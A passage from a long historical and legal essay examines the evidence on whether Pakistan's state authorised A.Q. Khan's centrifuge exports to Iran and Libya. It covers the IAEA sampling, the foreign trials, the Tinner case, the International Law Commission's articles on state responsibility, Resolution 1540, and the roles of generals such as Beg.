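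Pakistan chose which parts to send, so if the particles had not matched, nobody could have told whether Iran was lying or Pakistan had sent the wrong parts. The match is harder to dismiss, because Pakistan is very unlikely to have produced one by accident.

The result is also evidence about Pakistan. New parts from a private workshop would not have carried highly enriched uranium, so at least some of what Iran received had probably been in a place where Pakistan handled the material, most obviously KRL. Other parts in a Dubai warehouse could have contaminated Iran's on the way, which is why the IAEA also took samples at the network's storage sites. If the parts did come from KRL, somebody moved them out past its guards, but the particles cannot show whether that person had permission.

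### What the customers and Tahir disclosed

Iran handed over its records slowly. In January 2005 it showed inspectors a single handwritten page recording a foreign intermediary's 1987 offer. The offer included a dismantled sample centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran had no written record of a second offer, made in the mid-1990s, for parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges, but it produced shipping documents for four deliveries in 1994 and 1995.

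Those documents exposed a mistake or a lie in Iran's account. Iran had said its representatives first met the intermediaries in October 1994, but the shipping papers dated the first delivery to January of that year. Iran then said that one of the representatives had made two earlier trips, in August and December 1993, and stamps in his passport appeared to confirm this. Customers' records were useful for dates and quantities, but they did not connect the sales to Pakistan's government, because Iran had dealt with intermediaries and maintained that it did not know where the parts came from.

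Libya was far more open, and by 2006 it was the only customer whose purchases investigators understood fairly completely, according to Albright. Switzerland's federal criminal court, the Bundesstrafgericht (2012), summarised the IAEA's findings. Khan met Libyan envoys in January 1984 and offered them enrichment technology. An agreement some years later brought Libya only unsatisfactory material. After the two sides renewed contact in 1995, Libya received 20 assembled P-1s and parts for 200 more in 1997, and two P-2s in September 2000. It then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the order to 10,000. Large quantities of parts began to arrive in December 2002, but Libya could not assemble them without the rotors.

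The equipment that Libya surrendered allowed a check on these statements. Horst Pütter, an engineer at Urenco, examined it and counted kits for 200 P-1s and about 20,000 separate P-2 parts, which included too few of the right kinds to build a working machine. His count fits Libya's account closely. Libya's openness also exposed a gap in Western intelligence. The seizure of the BBC China's cargo had missed motor assemblies from Turkey, which travelled on to Libya. Albright says American agents had not known that the assemblies were on board.

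Tahir, the network's manager in Dubai, gave the most detailed inside account. He talked to the Malaysian police, answered questions for a German court and spoke to Swiss prosecutors by telephone. He said Khan had introduced him to a Libyan delegation in 1997, first arranged for centrifuges to go to Libya from Pakistan, and then hired outside specialists to supply parts. The Swiss court found that his account agreed with Pütter's analysis. It also noted that nobody appeared to have formally bound either man to the duties of a witness or expert, so it could not give their statements the full weight of testimony.

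According to Tahir, the first machines came from Pakistan, which matters to whether the government authorised the exports. But Tahir worked for Khan, not the government, and had first-hand knowledge only of Khan's orders.

Even in Libya's case, the source of its uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, remained in dispute. Libya had ordered 20 tonnes. Kerr writes that the Malaysian police reported a shipment from Pakistan, while American officials said in 2005 that the material came from North Korea and that a broker in Pakistan's network had arranged the sale. Officials who spoke to Arms Control Today doubted the American version. The State Department said it had no evidence that Pakistan's government had authorised the transfer.

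### The trials abroad

Criminal courts in three countries dealt with Khan's suppliers. In South Africa, police raided the workshop making Libya's gas-handling system in September 2004 and found 11 containers packed for shipment, along with extensive documents on centrifuges. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that two of the men responsible, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, received sentences of up to 18 years but served only a conditional term, mostly under house arrest. In October 2008, a Stuttgart court convicted Gotthard Lerch, who had organised that work, under a shortened procedure and sentenced him to five and a half years, of which he served two. The court found that Khan had planned the plant for Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Malaysia held Tahir for four years under its internal security law and never charged him.

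The Swiss case against Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco, was the longest, and much of its evidence did not survive. Prosecutors opened a formal investigation in October 2004. They asked the United States for legal assistance in the spring and summer of 2005, and Albright helped them write to a senior State Department official that winter. By May 2006 they had not received even an acknowledgement. Libya, by contrast, had let them interview witnesses in Tripoli.

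It later became clear that Washington had kept silent because the Tinners had worked for the CIA. Friedrich told the court that the family had signed a million-dollar contract with a CIA front company on 18 June 2003. American officials urged Switzerland to treat the family leniently and not to prosecute the CIA's agents.

The Tinners' computers also contained nuclear weapon designs, which Albright (2008) describes in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* as smaller and more sophisticated than the Chinese design found in Libya. Crail writes in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that investigators believed one was Pakistani. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs, and Khan told a Swiss newspaper that neither he nor his country had anything to do with the plans, according to Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*.

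On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet secretly ordered the destruction of everything seized from the family. Albright and Rietz put the total at about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. The president, Pascal Couchepin, later said the government had wanted to keep the designs from terrorists. The justice ministry had expected the decision to end the prosecution.

In *Fall Tinner* (2009), the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, called the cabinet's order disproportionate. It found that the weapon designs could have been separated from the other material in time and faced no specific threat when the cabinet acted. The United States had proposed handing the designs to a recognised nuclear-weapon state that would still let Swiss prosecutors consult them, but the cabinet never discussed this.

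The prosecution survived by accident when, in December 2008, the prosecutor found a forgotten copy of a 2006 police report in his office's archive, with 39 binders of attachments (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, *Jahresbericht 2009*, 2010). The three Tinners pleaded guilty, and in September 2012 the court gave Friedrich a suspended sentence of 24 months and sentenced Marco to 41 months and Urs to 50. The sons had already served their time while awaiting trial. The judges thought the sentences too short but accepted them because the prosecutors doubted they could prove their case at a full trial. Since the records of the family's work for the CIA were gone, the court could not determine whether the Tinners had helped to expose Libya's programme or even sabotaged it.

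The destruction of the files helped anyone who wanted to claim that they would have cleared him. Khan told a Japanese news agency in May 2008 that they would have gone "a long way" towards proving his innocence. An engineer accused of designing controls for the centrifuges said that the lost files included online chats that could have exonerated him. The judge refused to drop the case on that ground but said that a court must weigh a lack of evidence in the defendant's favour (Bundesstrafgericht 2014).

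That rule is fair to a defendant when the state has destroyed the evidence. It would make little sense to apply it to Pakistan, which was itself withholding the witness. Still, the Swiss case is a reason not to read too much into official secrecy. The United States withheld evidence and Switzerland destroyed it, and nobody suspected either government of running Khan's network.

The trials established what the suppliers had made, for whom and for how much. They could not establish who was backing Khan, because his suppliers dealt with him and Tahir. Friedrich Tinner said he had assumed in 1998 that the centrifuges were for Pakistan, and Urs said much the same about his early work. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, but the excuse was plausible because Khan ran a state laboratory that did buy such goods, and a supplier could not easily tell a government order from a private one.

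### Khan's private papers

In September 2011 Fox News published documents that Khan had given to the journalist Simon Henderson. They included the ISI report, a letter to Khan's wife, Hendrina, and a statement often called his confession, though Lewis thought it "hardly contrite". Fox also published a reply from General Karamat, whom Khan had accused of taking a bribe. Karamat denied the accusation, which is connected with a disputed 1998 letter from a North Korean official.

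Khan had a stake in how his story was told, so his claims are most useful where somebody else can check them. Lewis found one he could check. Khan wrote in his statement that North Korea already had a few weapons because, according to a senior North Korean, the Russians had supplied 200 kilograms of plutonium and weapon designs in the mid-1950s. If so, Khan's own help would have mattered much less.

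Lewis compared the figure with estimates of Soviet output by Anatoli Diakov, a Russian physicist. The Soviet Union produced 349 kilograms of plutonium in 1955 and lost about 13% in processing, which left roughly 304 kilograms. A gift of 200 kilograms would have taken two-thirds of that. Even in 1959, when output had reached 1,210 kilograms, it would have taken nearly a fifth. Moscow was building up its own arsenal at the time, and studies based on Soviet archives show no sign of such a transfer. Lewis concluded that the story was not credible and that Khan "would say just about anything" to evade responsibility.

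The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. Khan was repeating what a North Korean had told him, and the North Korean had his own reasons to boast. Khan may have believed it. Still, the check shows that he passed on an implausible story that suited him, which is a reason to want corroboration for his others. His claims about the generals are harder to test, because private conversations can't be checked against production figures.

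The check was possible only because the original text had become public. Henderson had earlier written that North Korea had received a stockpile of highly enriched uranium from Stalin. Khan's statement refers to plutonium, and to a date after Stalin's death. Lewis attributed the difference to an innocent mistake, but it shows how easily a second-hand account can go wrong. Nearly everything foreign governments had from Khan was second-hand.

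### What remained for Khan to answer

The evidence from outside Pakistan answered some questions well:

| Evidence | What it answered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's written answers and the ISI report | What Pakistan was willing to admit | Whether the answers were complete, or Khan's own |
| Particle comparison | Most of the highly enriched uranium in Iran probably came from abroad | Who let the contaminated parts leave Pakistan |
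| Iranian records | Dates and some contents of the offers | Full deliveries, and any official role in Pakistan |
| Libyan records and hardware | What Libya ordered and received | Where its uranium hexafluoride came from |
| Tahir's statements and the foreign trials | Who made and shipped the parts | Who, if anyone, gave Khan orders |
| Khan's private papers | Khan's version of events | Whether his superiors had approved |

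When the IISS published its study in 2007, the institute's head, John Chipman, said there were still "too many unanswered questions" about Pakistani technology in Iran and North Korea to conclude that Pakistan had done all it could, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran*.

Questioning Khan would not have settled the matter by itself, because he had lied to investigators before and would have shaped his account to suit his own interests. An interview would have been useful for details that others could check, such as which aircraft carried the centrifuges, which officer signed for them at KRL's gate and which bank accounts received the money. Only Pakistan could have checked most of those details, using its own records.

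Washington's repeated statements that it had no evidence of official involvement are only limited evidence that officials were not involved. Finding no evidence counts against involvement only if the search would probably have found any that existed. American and IAEA investigators searched Libya, Iran and the suppliers' workshops, but any written approval, or any officer who remembered giving one, would have been in Pakistan.

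## When does an official's secret export count as an act of the state?

Nobody outside Pakistan has produced an order for Khan's exports, and perhaps none ever existed. Whether one existed matters much less to an international lawyer than to a historian, because a state can be legally responsible for what its officials do against their instructions. Someone who calls the exports Pakistani state policy may mean that the country's leaders decided on them, that Pakistan is legally responsible for them, or that other governments should blame Pakistan. Attribution, which means establishing who is responsible for an act, can therefore be historical, legal or political, and the three can lead to different conclusions about the same shipment.

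A smuggling case from 1984 suggests that politics can determine whether a government is blamed, regardless of the facts. That July, American customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, for trying to smuggle out krytrons, high-speed switches that can help to trigger a nuclear weapon. After a plea bargain, he faced little punishment beyond deportation. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reproduces internal American papers on the case. The journalist Seymour Hersh asked officials whether intercepted messages showed that Pakistan's government had sent Vaid, and they refused to discuss intelligence. State Department lawyers had wanted a vigorous prosecution, but Arch Turrentine, an arms control official, conceded that the department may have held back "for fear of upsetting US-Pakistani relations". American aid to the Afghan resistance then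 went through Pakistan, so Washington had a strong reason not to blame Pakistan's government, whoever had sent Vaid. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress worried after Khan's exposure that the need for Pakistan's cooperation would soften the American response again.

### Who decided: a scale of involvement

Who decided on an export is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from deal to deal. Fitzpatrick told the IAEA's scientific forum in 2007 that Khan was both an official and a businessman, to a degree that varied with the circumstances, and that Pakistan's complicity "ranged along a spectrum". He put Khan's purchases for Pakistan's own programme at the official end and the almost entirely private sales to Libya at the other.

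The difficulty with this spectrum is that its official end consists of imports. Nobody disputes that Pakistan authorised those. Sokolski similarly runs the two trades together when he writes that previous governments tolerated, and at times sanctioned, Khan's "export-import activities". A reader could accept that sentence and still believe that no leader had approved a single export. A scale for the exports alone needs finer steps:

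| Step | Test | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the leadership | Whoever had the final say on nuclear matters decided on the transfer, and Khan carried it out | An instruction older than the deal; payment into state funds |
| Approved by one faction | Someone with power over KRL consented, and others who shared that power did not know | Consent from one office; surprise or protest from another |
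| Knowingly tolerated | Leaders knew, could have stopped the transfer and let it go on | A specific warning that reached them, then no action |
| Ignored through negligence | Leaders did not know, but ordinary checks would have told them | Missing audits; guards with nobody to report to |
| Concealed from the leadership | Leaders did not know, and Khan's deception would have beaten reasonable checks | Forged papers; goods that never passed through Pakistan |

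Khan's transfers were authorised if the leadership ordered them or a faction approved them. If officials knew about them and let them continue, the state acquiesced. If the transfers went on because of negligence or concealment, Khan was an insider acting without authorisation.

"The leadership" has to mean the people who could give or refuse permission at the time. Under the troika of president, prime minister and army chief, a sale that only the army chief approved would count as approved by a faction, however powerful he was. The scale also measures involvement, not blame, and fifteen years of negligence might do more harm than one approved shipment.

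Toleration differs from negligence in that leaders know about the exports, but it is hard to say what counts as knowing. Leaders who suspect a subordinate and deliberately avoid finding out more do not strictly know. It seems fair to treat them as if they did, provided they had the power to investigate, since otherwise leaders could avoid responsibility by choosing not to look. Musharraf's case is harder to classify. He did act, removing Khan from KRL in 2001 partly on suspicion, but this did not stop the deliveries to Libya.

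The line between negligence and concealment is no easier to draw, because every insider conceals something. It depends on how much deception Khan needed. Lin, in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, quotes an aide close to Musharraf who said that Khan had "a complete blank check" and could go anywhere and buy anything. If this is true, Khan hardly needed to deceive anyone, though the aide presumably meant it as an excuse for the government. Negligence would then explain how machines left KRL's own stores better than concealment does. It fits the parts from Malaysia less well, since Pakistani guards were never in a position to stop them.

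### Whose act it was in law

The standard rules are the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. Much of their text restates customary law, which binds states without a treaty, and the International Court of Justice had already relied on an earlier draft of article 4. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001. No court has ruled on Pakistan's responsibility for Khan's exports, so how the articles apply to them is debatable.

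Under article 4, the conduct of any organ of the state is an act of the state. "Organ" includes ministries, local councils and individual office holders of any rank, and a government cannot avoid responsibility by denying a body that status in its own law. On that definition KRL, as a state laboratory, was plainly an organ, and so was Khan as its head. An organ's commercial dealings count too, so centrifuge sales are not excluded for being commercial.

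Pakistan might reply that KRL was a separate enterprise, with its own budget and a sideline in conventional arms. Article 5 would then apply. It covers bodies outside the state's structure that national law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, but only when they are using that authority. A railway company with police powers, for example, acts for the state when it arrests someone but not when it sells tickets. On this view, enriching uranium for bombs would be governmental, but selling old centrifuges might be more like selling tickets. This defence requires that KRL was not a state organ, but a prime minister had set up the laboratory to make bomb fuel, which suggests that it was.

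Article 7 deals with the defence that Pakistan offered. An organ's conduct remains an act of the state even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", provided it was acting in its official capacity. The reason for the rule goes back at least to 1898, when Italy, in a dispute with Peru, asked other governments for their opinions. Spain answered that without such a rule there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an agent had acted on orders. The Khan affair presents the same problem, because outsiders rarely see a government's internal instructions. If a government could avoid responsibility by pointing to those instructions, it would also have every reason to write ones that cleared it.

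The classic case is Caire, which a French-Mexican claims commission decided in 1929. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, and when that failed they took him to a barracks and shot him. Nobody supposed that Mexico had wanted this, but the commission held it responsible because the men had acted under cover of their rank and had "used means placed at their disposal on account of that status".

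Much of what Khan used fits that phrase. Some of the machines he sold came from Pakistan, and he used KRL staff and suppliers he had first dealt with as a buyer for the state. Even if he did it for money, as Musharraf said, improper motives are irrelevant under the articles. The Commission's example of unauthorised conduct covered by article 7 is an official who takes a bribe to conclude a transaction. So Pakistan may be responsible even if Musharraf is right that Khan betrayed his country.

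But article 7 does not cover what an official does as a private person. In the Mallén case, a commission examined two acts by one official and attributed to the state only the one he had committed, abusively, in his official capacity. A tribunal would ask whether Khan appeared to be acting with authority. Pakistan could argue that customers who never saw Khan could hardly have relied on his office, since he worked in secret through middlemen in Dubai and Iran claimed not to know where its parts came from. The argument is strongest for Libya after March 2001, when Khan no longer ran KRL and foreign workshops were making the parts. It is weakest for the 20 assembled P-1s that reached Libya in 1997, which, according to Tahir, Khan had arranged to send from Pakistan.

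The distinction between official and private conduct may also stop mattering when the conduct recurs so often that an attentive government would have noticed and stopped it. This is a problem for Pakistan, because Khan's exports went on for some 16 years. A government that failed to notice them for lack of attention is negligent in the table's terms, so on this reading it can be in the same legal position as one that watched and did nothing. Only well-hidden private dealing would clearly not count as an act of the state.

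If a tribunal did treat Khan as a private trader, article 8 would govern, and Pakistan would be responsible only if he had acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. This test is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for the rebels' abuses in general. For that, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. Money and even a high degree of dependence were not enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control" in its Tadić judgment, but it was deciding which laws of war applied, and the Court kept to effective control in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

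If Khan was a private individual, therefore, whether his sales were Pakistan's acts would depend on the missing order. An instruction from the leadership would be enough, and an instruction from a single general very probably would be too, since a general is also an organ of the state. Consent is less certain, because permitting a sale is different from directing it, and knowingly tolerating one would not suffice. If Khan was acting as an official, the same evidence would hardly matter. In that case, when he told Tahir to ship centrifuges, Tahir was also acting on a state's instructions, even if nobody else in Islamabad had heard of Tahir.

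The Commission deliberately left questions of proof out of the articles. The articles determine which facts a court would need, but not how sure it would have to be of them.

### Did the pardon adopt the exports?

A government can also take on responsibility afterwards. Under article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. The best-known example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, although it faulted Iran for failing to protect the embassy. The court held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini announced that it would continue and other Iranian authorities endorsed it.

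Musharraf's pardon of Khan was not adoption under Article 11, which requires a state to accept the conduct clearly and unequivocally as its own. Even stated approval is not enough, and Musharraf did not approve of the sales. A pardon implies that someone else committed the offence, and Musharraf insisted that the exports had been Khan's doing.

A government that keeps the proceeds of a secret export could come closer to adopting the export as its own act. In an arbitration that ended in 1956, a tribunal held Greece liable for the breach of a lighthouse concession. Crete had begun the breach while it was an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire, but Greece had endorsed it as a regular transaction and continued it. By analogy, a Pakistani government that discovered one of Khan's deals and kept collecting the customer's payments would have trouble disowning it. The evidence for such a case would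 be bank records and delivery notes, and a pardon would add little to it.

The pardon could also matter as Pakistan's own conduct. Musharraf was undoubtedly an organ of the state when he signed it, so if Pakistan had a duty to punish people who exported nuclear technology, the pardon might have breached that duty regardless of who had authorised the sales. But it is hard to find such a duty as of February 2004.

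### Which obligation did the exports break?

A state is responsible for an act only if the act also breached an obligation that bound the state at the time, and Pakistan has a much stronger case on this point.

The obvious rule to apply is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members promise not to supply enrichment equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and accounts, cover the material the equipment will process. Pakistan was never a member, so this promise did not bind it. Iran and Libya were members and had obligations to declare what they were doing. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility does not make Pakistan responsible for helping them breach those obligations. It applies to a state that assists another's wrongful act only if the act would also have been wrongful had the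 assisting state committed it, and Pakistan had not promised the IAEA to declare its own enrichment.

The remaining question is what Pakistan had told other governments, above all Washington. In July 1982 President Reagan sent General Vernon Walters to confront Zia in secret about Pakistan's nuclear purchasing, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Zia replied to Reagan that Pakistan had neither possessed nor "transmitted any designs or specifications" of weapon components to anyone, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan assured US it wouldn't acquire nuclear bomb, reveal CIA documents* reported. Secretary of State George Shultz warned that year that Zia was breaking his assurances, and he feared that the technology might reach "unstable Arab countries". When Zia visited the White House in December, Reagan's limits included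 a ban on transferring technology for nuclear devices, according to the National Security Archive. Washington had therefore raised the possibility of exports some four years before Iran became a customer.

Tertrais, in the volume edited by Sokolski, writes that Pakistan's exports went ahead despite two written assurances to the United States, from Zia in November 1984 and from President Ghulam Ishaq Khan in October 1990. Zia's letter is a weaker assurance than this suggests. According to Burr, Zia wrote on 7 November 1984 that Pakistan had "no intention whatsoever to manufacture or explode a nuclear device" and that its enrichment was only for research and fuel. He also promised to do nothing to embarrass Reagan's administration. He did not address Reagan's request that Pakistan enrich uranium to no more than 5%, and Burr mentions no undertaking about exports. Selling centrifuges to Iran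 did eventually embarrass Washington, but no court would treat Zia's promise not to embarrass the administration as a binding obligation.

Tertrais does not give the wording of the Pakistani president's assurance, which dates from October 1990. On 1 October President George H.W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no military nuclear programme, which made American sanctions inevitable. An Iraqi memorandum dated 6 October, in the Wilson Center's *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group* (1990), records an offer from A.Q. Khan to help Baghdad enrich uranium and build a nuclear weapon. The Iraqis suspected a trap. Fitzpatrick thinks the offer was a private venture by the network, but says the evidence is too thin for firm conclusions. If he is right, the Pakistani president could have given his assurance in good faith.

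Later denials are no more binding. *Page 26 from FCO 177-8* (2023), a British document about a visit by Pakistan's army chief, General Asif Nawaz, records that he denied any transfer of nuclear technology to third countries. In the same conversation he repeated that Pakistan had no nuclear device, so his denial deserves little weight as evidence. It has even less legal weight, because a statement about the past, true or false, is not a promise about the future.

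A written assurance can create a legal obligation if it is clear and the government intends to be bound. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Zia's letters were not clear, and they read more like attempts to keep American aid than like commitments. Even if they had been binding, Pakistan would have owed the obligation to the United States, and the Bush administration of 2004 had no wish to complain. The most defensible conclusion is that many of the exports were probably acts of the Pakistani state in law, but probably broke no rule that bound Pakistan at the time.

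### Resolution 1540 and "lawful authority"

On 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after Khan's broadcast, the UN Security Council closed part of this gap by adopting Resolution 1540. The Council declared the spread of such weapons a threat to international peace and acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allowed it to set rules that bind every state, as a Chatham House briefing explains. The resolution therefore bound Pakistan, even though it had stayed outside the treaty.

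The UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) forbids states to support non-State actors who try to acquire, make or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to outlaw such activity and keep effective controls over the relevant materials and equipment. It defines a non-State actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Under this definition, the head of a state laboratory who sells centrifuges without permission is a non-State actor despite being a state employee, although article 7 may make the same sale an act of his state. The two rules are consistent because the definition determines whom a government must police, and article 7 determines who is responsible to other governments when it fails to do so.

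The word "lawful" is harder to apply. Suppose a general privately tells a laboratory head to go ahead with a sale. If one general's private approval is not lawful authority, the seller is a non-State actor, and the general's help may be the kind of state support that the resolution forbids. If it is lawful authority, the seller is acting for the state and the ban on support does not apply to him. The ban would then cover a partly authorised sale but not one that the whole government had formally approved, at least where the buyer was another government.

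Pakistan's rules would not have settled whether an export was lawful. According to Lin, regulations issued from 1998 onwards required a certificate from the PAEC for nuclear exports, so Khan would have had to apply to his rivals. But the rules of November 2000 exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence, and an official of the Export Promotion Bureau could waive the requirements for any enterprise. Khan does not appear to have used these loopholes, but they show how easily a government could have called an export lawful or unlawful afterwards.

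In September 2004 Pakistan's parliament passed a stricter export law, with prison terms of up to 14 years. The country's foreign minister said it would not apply to past conduct, so it did not affect Khan and his colleagues. Resolution 1540 does not apply to their earlier exports either.

The duty to maintain controls is probably the most useful part of the resolution for later cases, since a government without effective controls is in breach whether it ordered a sale, tolerated it or knew nothing about it. Fitzpatrick told Congress that the resolution had made states responsible, for the first time, for what leaves their borders. But he called the follow-up in its first three years feeble, and the resolution provided no way to verify that the controls worked.

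## Which Pakistani leaders knew of the dealings with Iran?

Several Pakistani leaders knew that Iran wanted nuclear technology, and General Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, very probably wanted to sell it. Linking any of them to the centrifuge parts Iran received is much harder. As far as the IAEA could establish, the parts arrived in 1987 and between 1994 and 1996, but most of the testimony about Pakistan's leaders concerns talks between 1989 and 1991.

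Tertrais, in Sokolski's volume, divides the dealings into three phases: limited cooperation under Zia from 1986 to 1988, a push by Beg and President Ghulam Ishaq Khan to expand it from 1988 to 1991, and closer cooperation from 1991 to 1995, when the main deliveries took place. His phases describe the politics well but match the deliveries less closely.

### What Iran received

Khan's network made its first known offer to Iran at a meeting in Dubai in 1987. According to *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (Lewis, 2005), which relies on The Washington Post, three Iranian officials attended, along with Heinz Mebus, a German who had studied with Khan, and a Dubai businessman named Farouq. This Farouq was Tahir's uncle, not the KRL scientist Mohammad Farooq.

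Iran later showed inspectors the network's one-page offer, which covered centrifuges and plant drawings. In Goldschmidt (2005), *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*, the IAEA's deputy head told its board that the offer also included equipment for turning uranium gas back into metal and casting it, a step towards making the core of a bomb. Iran says it bought only some components of two dismantled P-1 centrifuges, with drawings. It also received a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, which it says it never requested. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007), the IAEA concluded that Iran's account of the 1987 centrifuge purchase was consistent with the agency's other information.

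In November 2007 Iran gave inspectors a letter about the purchase, dated 28 February 1987, from the head of its atomic energy organisation to the prime minister, who had endorsed it on 5 March. Nobody has produced an equivalent Pakistani document, but Iran took two decades to disclose its letter, and no foreign inspector has searched Pakistan's files.

The second and much larger transfer grew out of an offer in 1993 and comprised parts for about 500 P-1s. Tertrais describes these as used, dismantled machines, which fits the highly enriched uranium that inspectors found on Iran's imported parts. The network delivered the parts to Iran between 1994 and 1996, although the IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of them. Iran complained about their quality, and in 1996 the network gave it a full set of P-2 drawings as compensation. Tertrais thought that three P-2 machines might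 also have reached Iran, but the IAEA found no credible evidence of this.

### Zia and the training agreement

In November 1986 the Pakistani press reported that Zia had responded favourably to an Iranian request for nuclear cooperation. In 1987 the PAEC and its Iranian counterpart signed a secret agreement that covered the training of Iranian scientists. At least six Iranians were to train at Pakistan's civil nuclear institute, according to a book quoted in *Iran and Dr Khan's ego*, a paper from the British-American think tank BASIC.

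This was an official agreement, and Zia very probably approved it. But it covered training by the PAEC and did not permit a rival state body to sell centrifuges. The same book mentions a separate arrangement under which Iranian students learned centrifuge technology at Khan's own laboratory. If Zia knew of that, the line between civil cooperation and enrichment would be much less clear. However, it is hard to tell when this training took place, because the book uses the laboratory's pre-1981 name.

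Zia seems to have wanted to keep the cooperation small. Tertrais writes that Zia did not want Iran to have the bomb and distrusted Khan as a publicity seeker. A former Pakistani ambassador to Iran said that in January 1988 Zia refused to help Iran master the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes that includes enrichment. Beg has also said that Zia turned down Iranian requests. Beg could easily have blamed Zia, who was dead by then, so his testimony counts somewhat in Zia's favour.

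Tertrais suggests that Khan "probably felt 'covered'" by Zia's approval of limited cooperation. This is plausible, though Tertrais offers no direct evidence of what Khan thought. It would make Zia responsible for giving vague permission, not for ordering the Dubai sale. Beg probably did not start the dealings either, at least not as the army's effective head, because he became vice army chief in 1987 and the chronology of meetings that Iran gave the IAEA begins in 1986.

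### What Beg wanted

Beg's interest in Iran was partly strategic and partly financial. He hoped to align Pakistan with Iran, Afghanistan and other Muslim states in what he called "strategic defiance" of the United States, according to *Rafsanjani wanted Benazir to clear $6bn nuclear deal* (Klasra, 2007), a newspaper summary of the IISS study. He also needed money for the army, especially once Washington looked likely to cut off aid.

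The earliest American evidence against Beg comes from Henry Rowen, an assistant defense secretary who met him in January 1990. According to APARC's *Pakistan threatened to give nukes to Iran, ex-officials say*, Rowen recalled Beg warning that Pakistan might be forced to share nuclear technology with Iran without adequate American support. Rowen was speaking years after the meeting and gave only the gist of Beg's words. But he also admitted that the US government had done little about the warning, and his willingness to embarrass his own side makes his account more credible. Dawn reported that Beg called the claim a "blatant lie" and part of a conspiracy to damage relations between Pakistan and Iran.

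If Rowen's memory is accurate, Beg made the threat to keep American aid, and he may have been bluffing. Rowen said the Americans could not tell. A general already selling centrifuges to Iran would also have taken a risk by drawing Washington's attention there. The threat is better evidence of Beg's attitude than of what he knew, since it implies he thought the army could give the technology away.

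The American ambassador, Robert Oakley, described a more definite plan. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Media, Generals, & Passion of AQ Khan* (2010), he said Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding with the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, under which Pakistan would help with Iran's nuclear programme and Iran would supply conventional weapons and oil. Beg opposed American policy in the region, which may have affected what both Americans remembered, but they described separate conversations more than a year apart.

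Two associates of Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister at the time, gave accounts that support Oakley's. Chaudhry Nisar Ali Khan, one of Sharif's aides, said that Beg had come to him in 1991 and suggested selling Iran nuclear technology, according to the same Arms Control Wonk post. Ishaq Dar, a former finance minister, said that Beg had spoken to Sharif himself about the money on offer. Both men belonged to the camp that the army overthrew in 1999, so they stood to benefit from a story in which a general proposes the sale and Sharif refuses it. Reports also differ on how much Dar said Iran would pay, with $20 billion in Newsline (2004) and $12 billion in a newspaper article that Tertrais cites.

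ISI also named Beg. *Khan's story* (Smith and Warrick 2010) reports that ISI's summary of the 2004 interrogations described him as favouring "very close cooperation" with Iran in the nuclear field, in return for money Iran had promised him for the defence budget. The admission is damaging because an army intelligence service would normally protect a former army chief. But Beg had been out of office for more than a decade, so he was easier to blame than a serving general. The summary also drew on the interrogations of Khan and four others, and may partly repeat Khan's own accusation.

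Beg's public remarks have undermined his denials. In 2006 the Associated Press reported that, by his own account, Iranian visitors asked him for a bomb in 1990 and he told them they could have one but "must make it yourself". Three years later he said on Pakistani television that he had "always" urged the transfer of nuclear arms to Iran. Jaishankar's *The collective complicity for AQ Khan* (2021) treats his public remarks as evidence of official complicity. They are strong evidence that he favoured such a transfer, but they do not show that he arranged any particular shipment. According to Klasra, the IISS study also treated his direct involvement as unconfirmed.

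### Khan's story about Beg and Imtiaz Ali

Khan gave the most detailed account in an 11-page statement written in 2004. He said that Ali Shamkhani, a senior Iranian officer, had flown to Islamabad to collect the nuclear bombs that Zia and then Beg had promised. According to Khan, when Admiral Iftikhar Ahmed Sirohey, chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs of staff, put Shamkhani off, Beg pressed Benazir Bhutto and her military aide to honour the commitment. Khan said the aide then told him to pack components of two discarded P-1 centrifuges, with two sets of drawings, for Iran.

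The aide was apparently General Imtiaz Ali, Bhutto's defence adviser. In a letter that Arms Control Wonk quotes, Khan wrote that Imtiaz had asked him for drawings and components, "probably with the blessings" of Bhutto and a retired general. The word "probably" suggests that Khan was guessing about Bhutto's approval.

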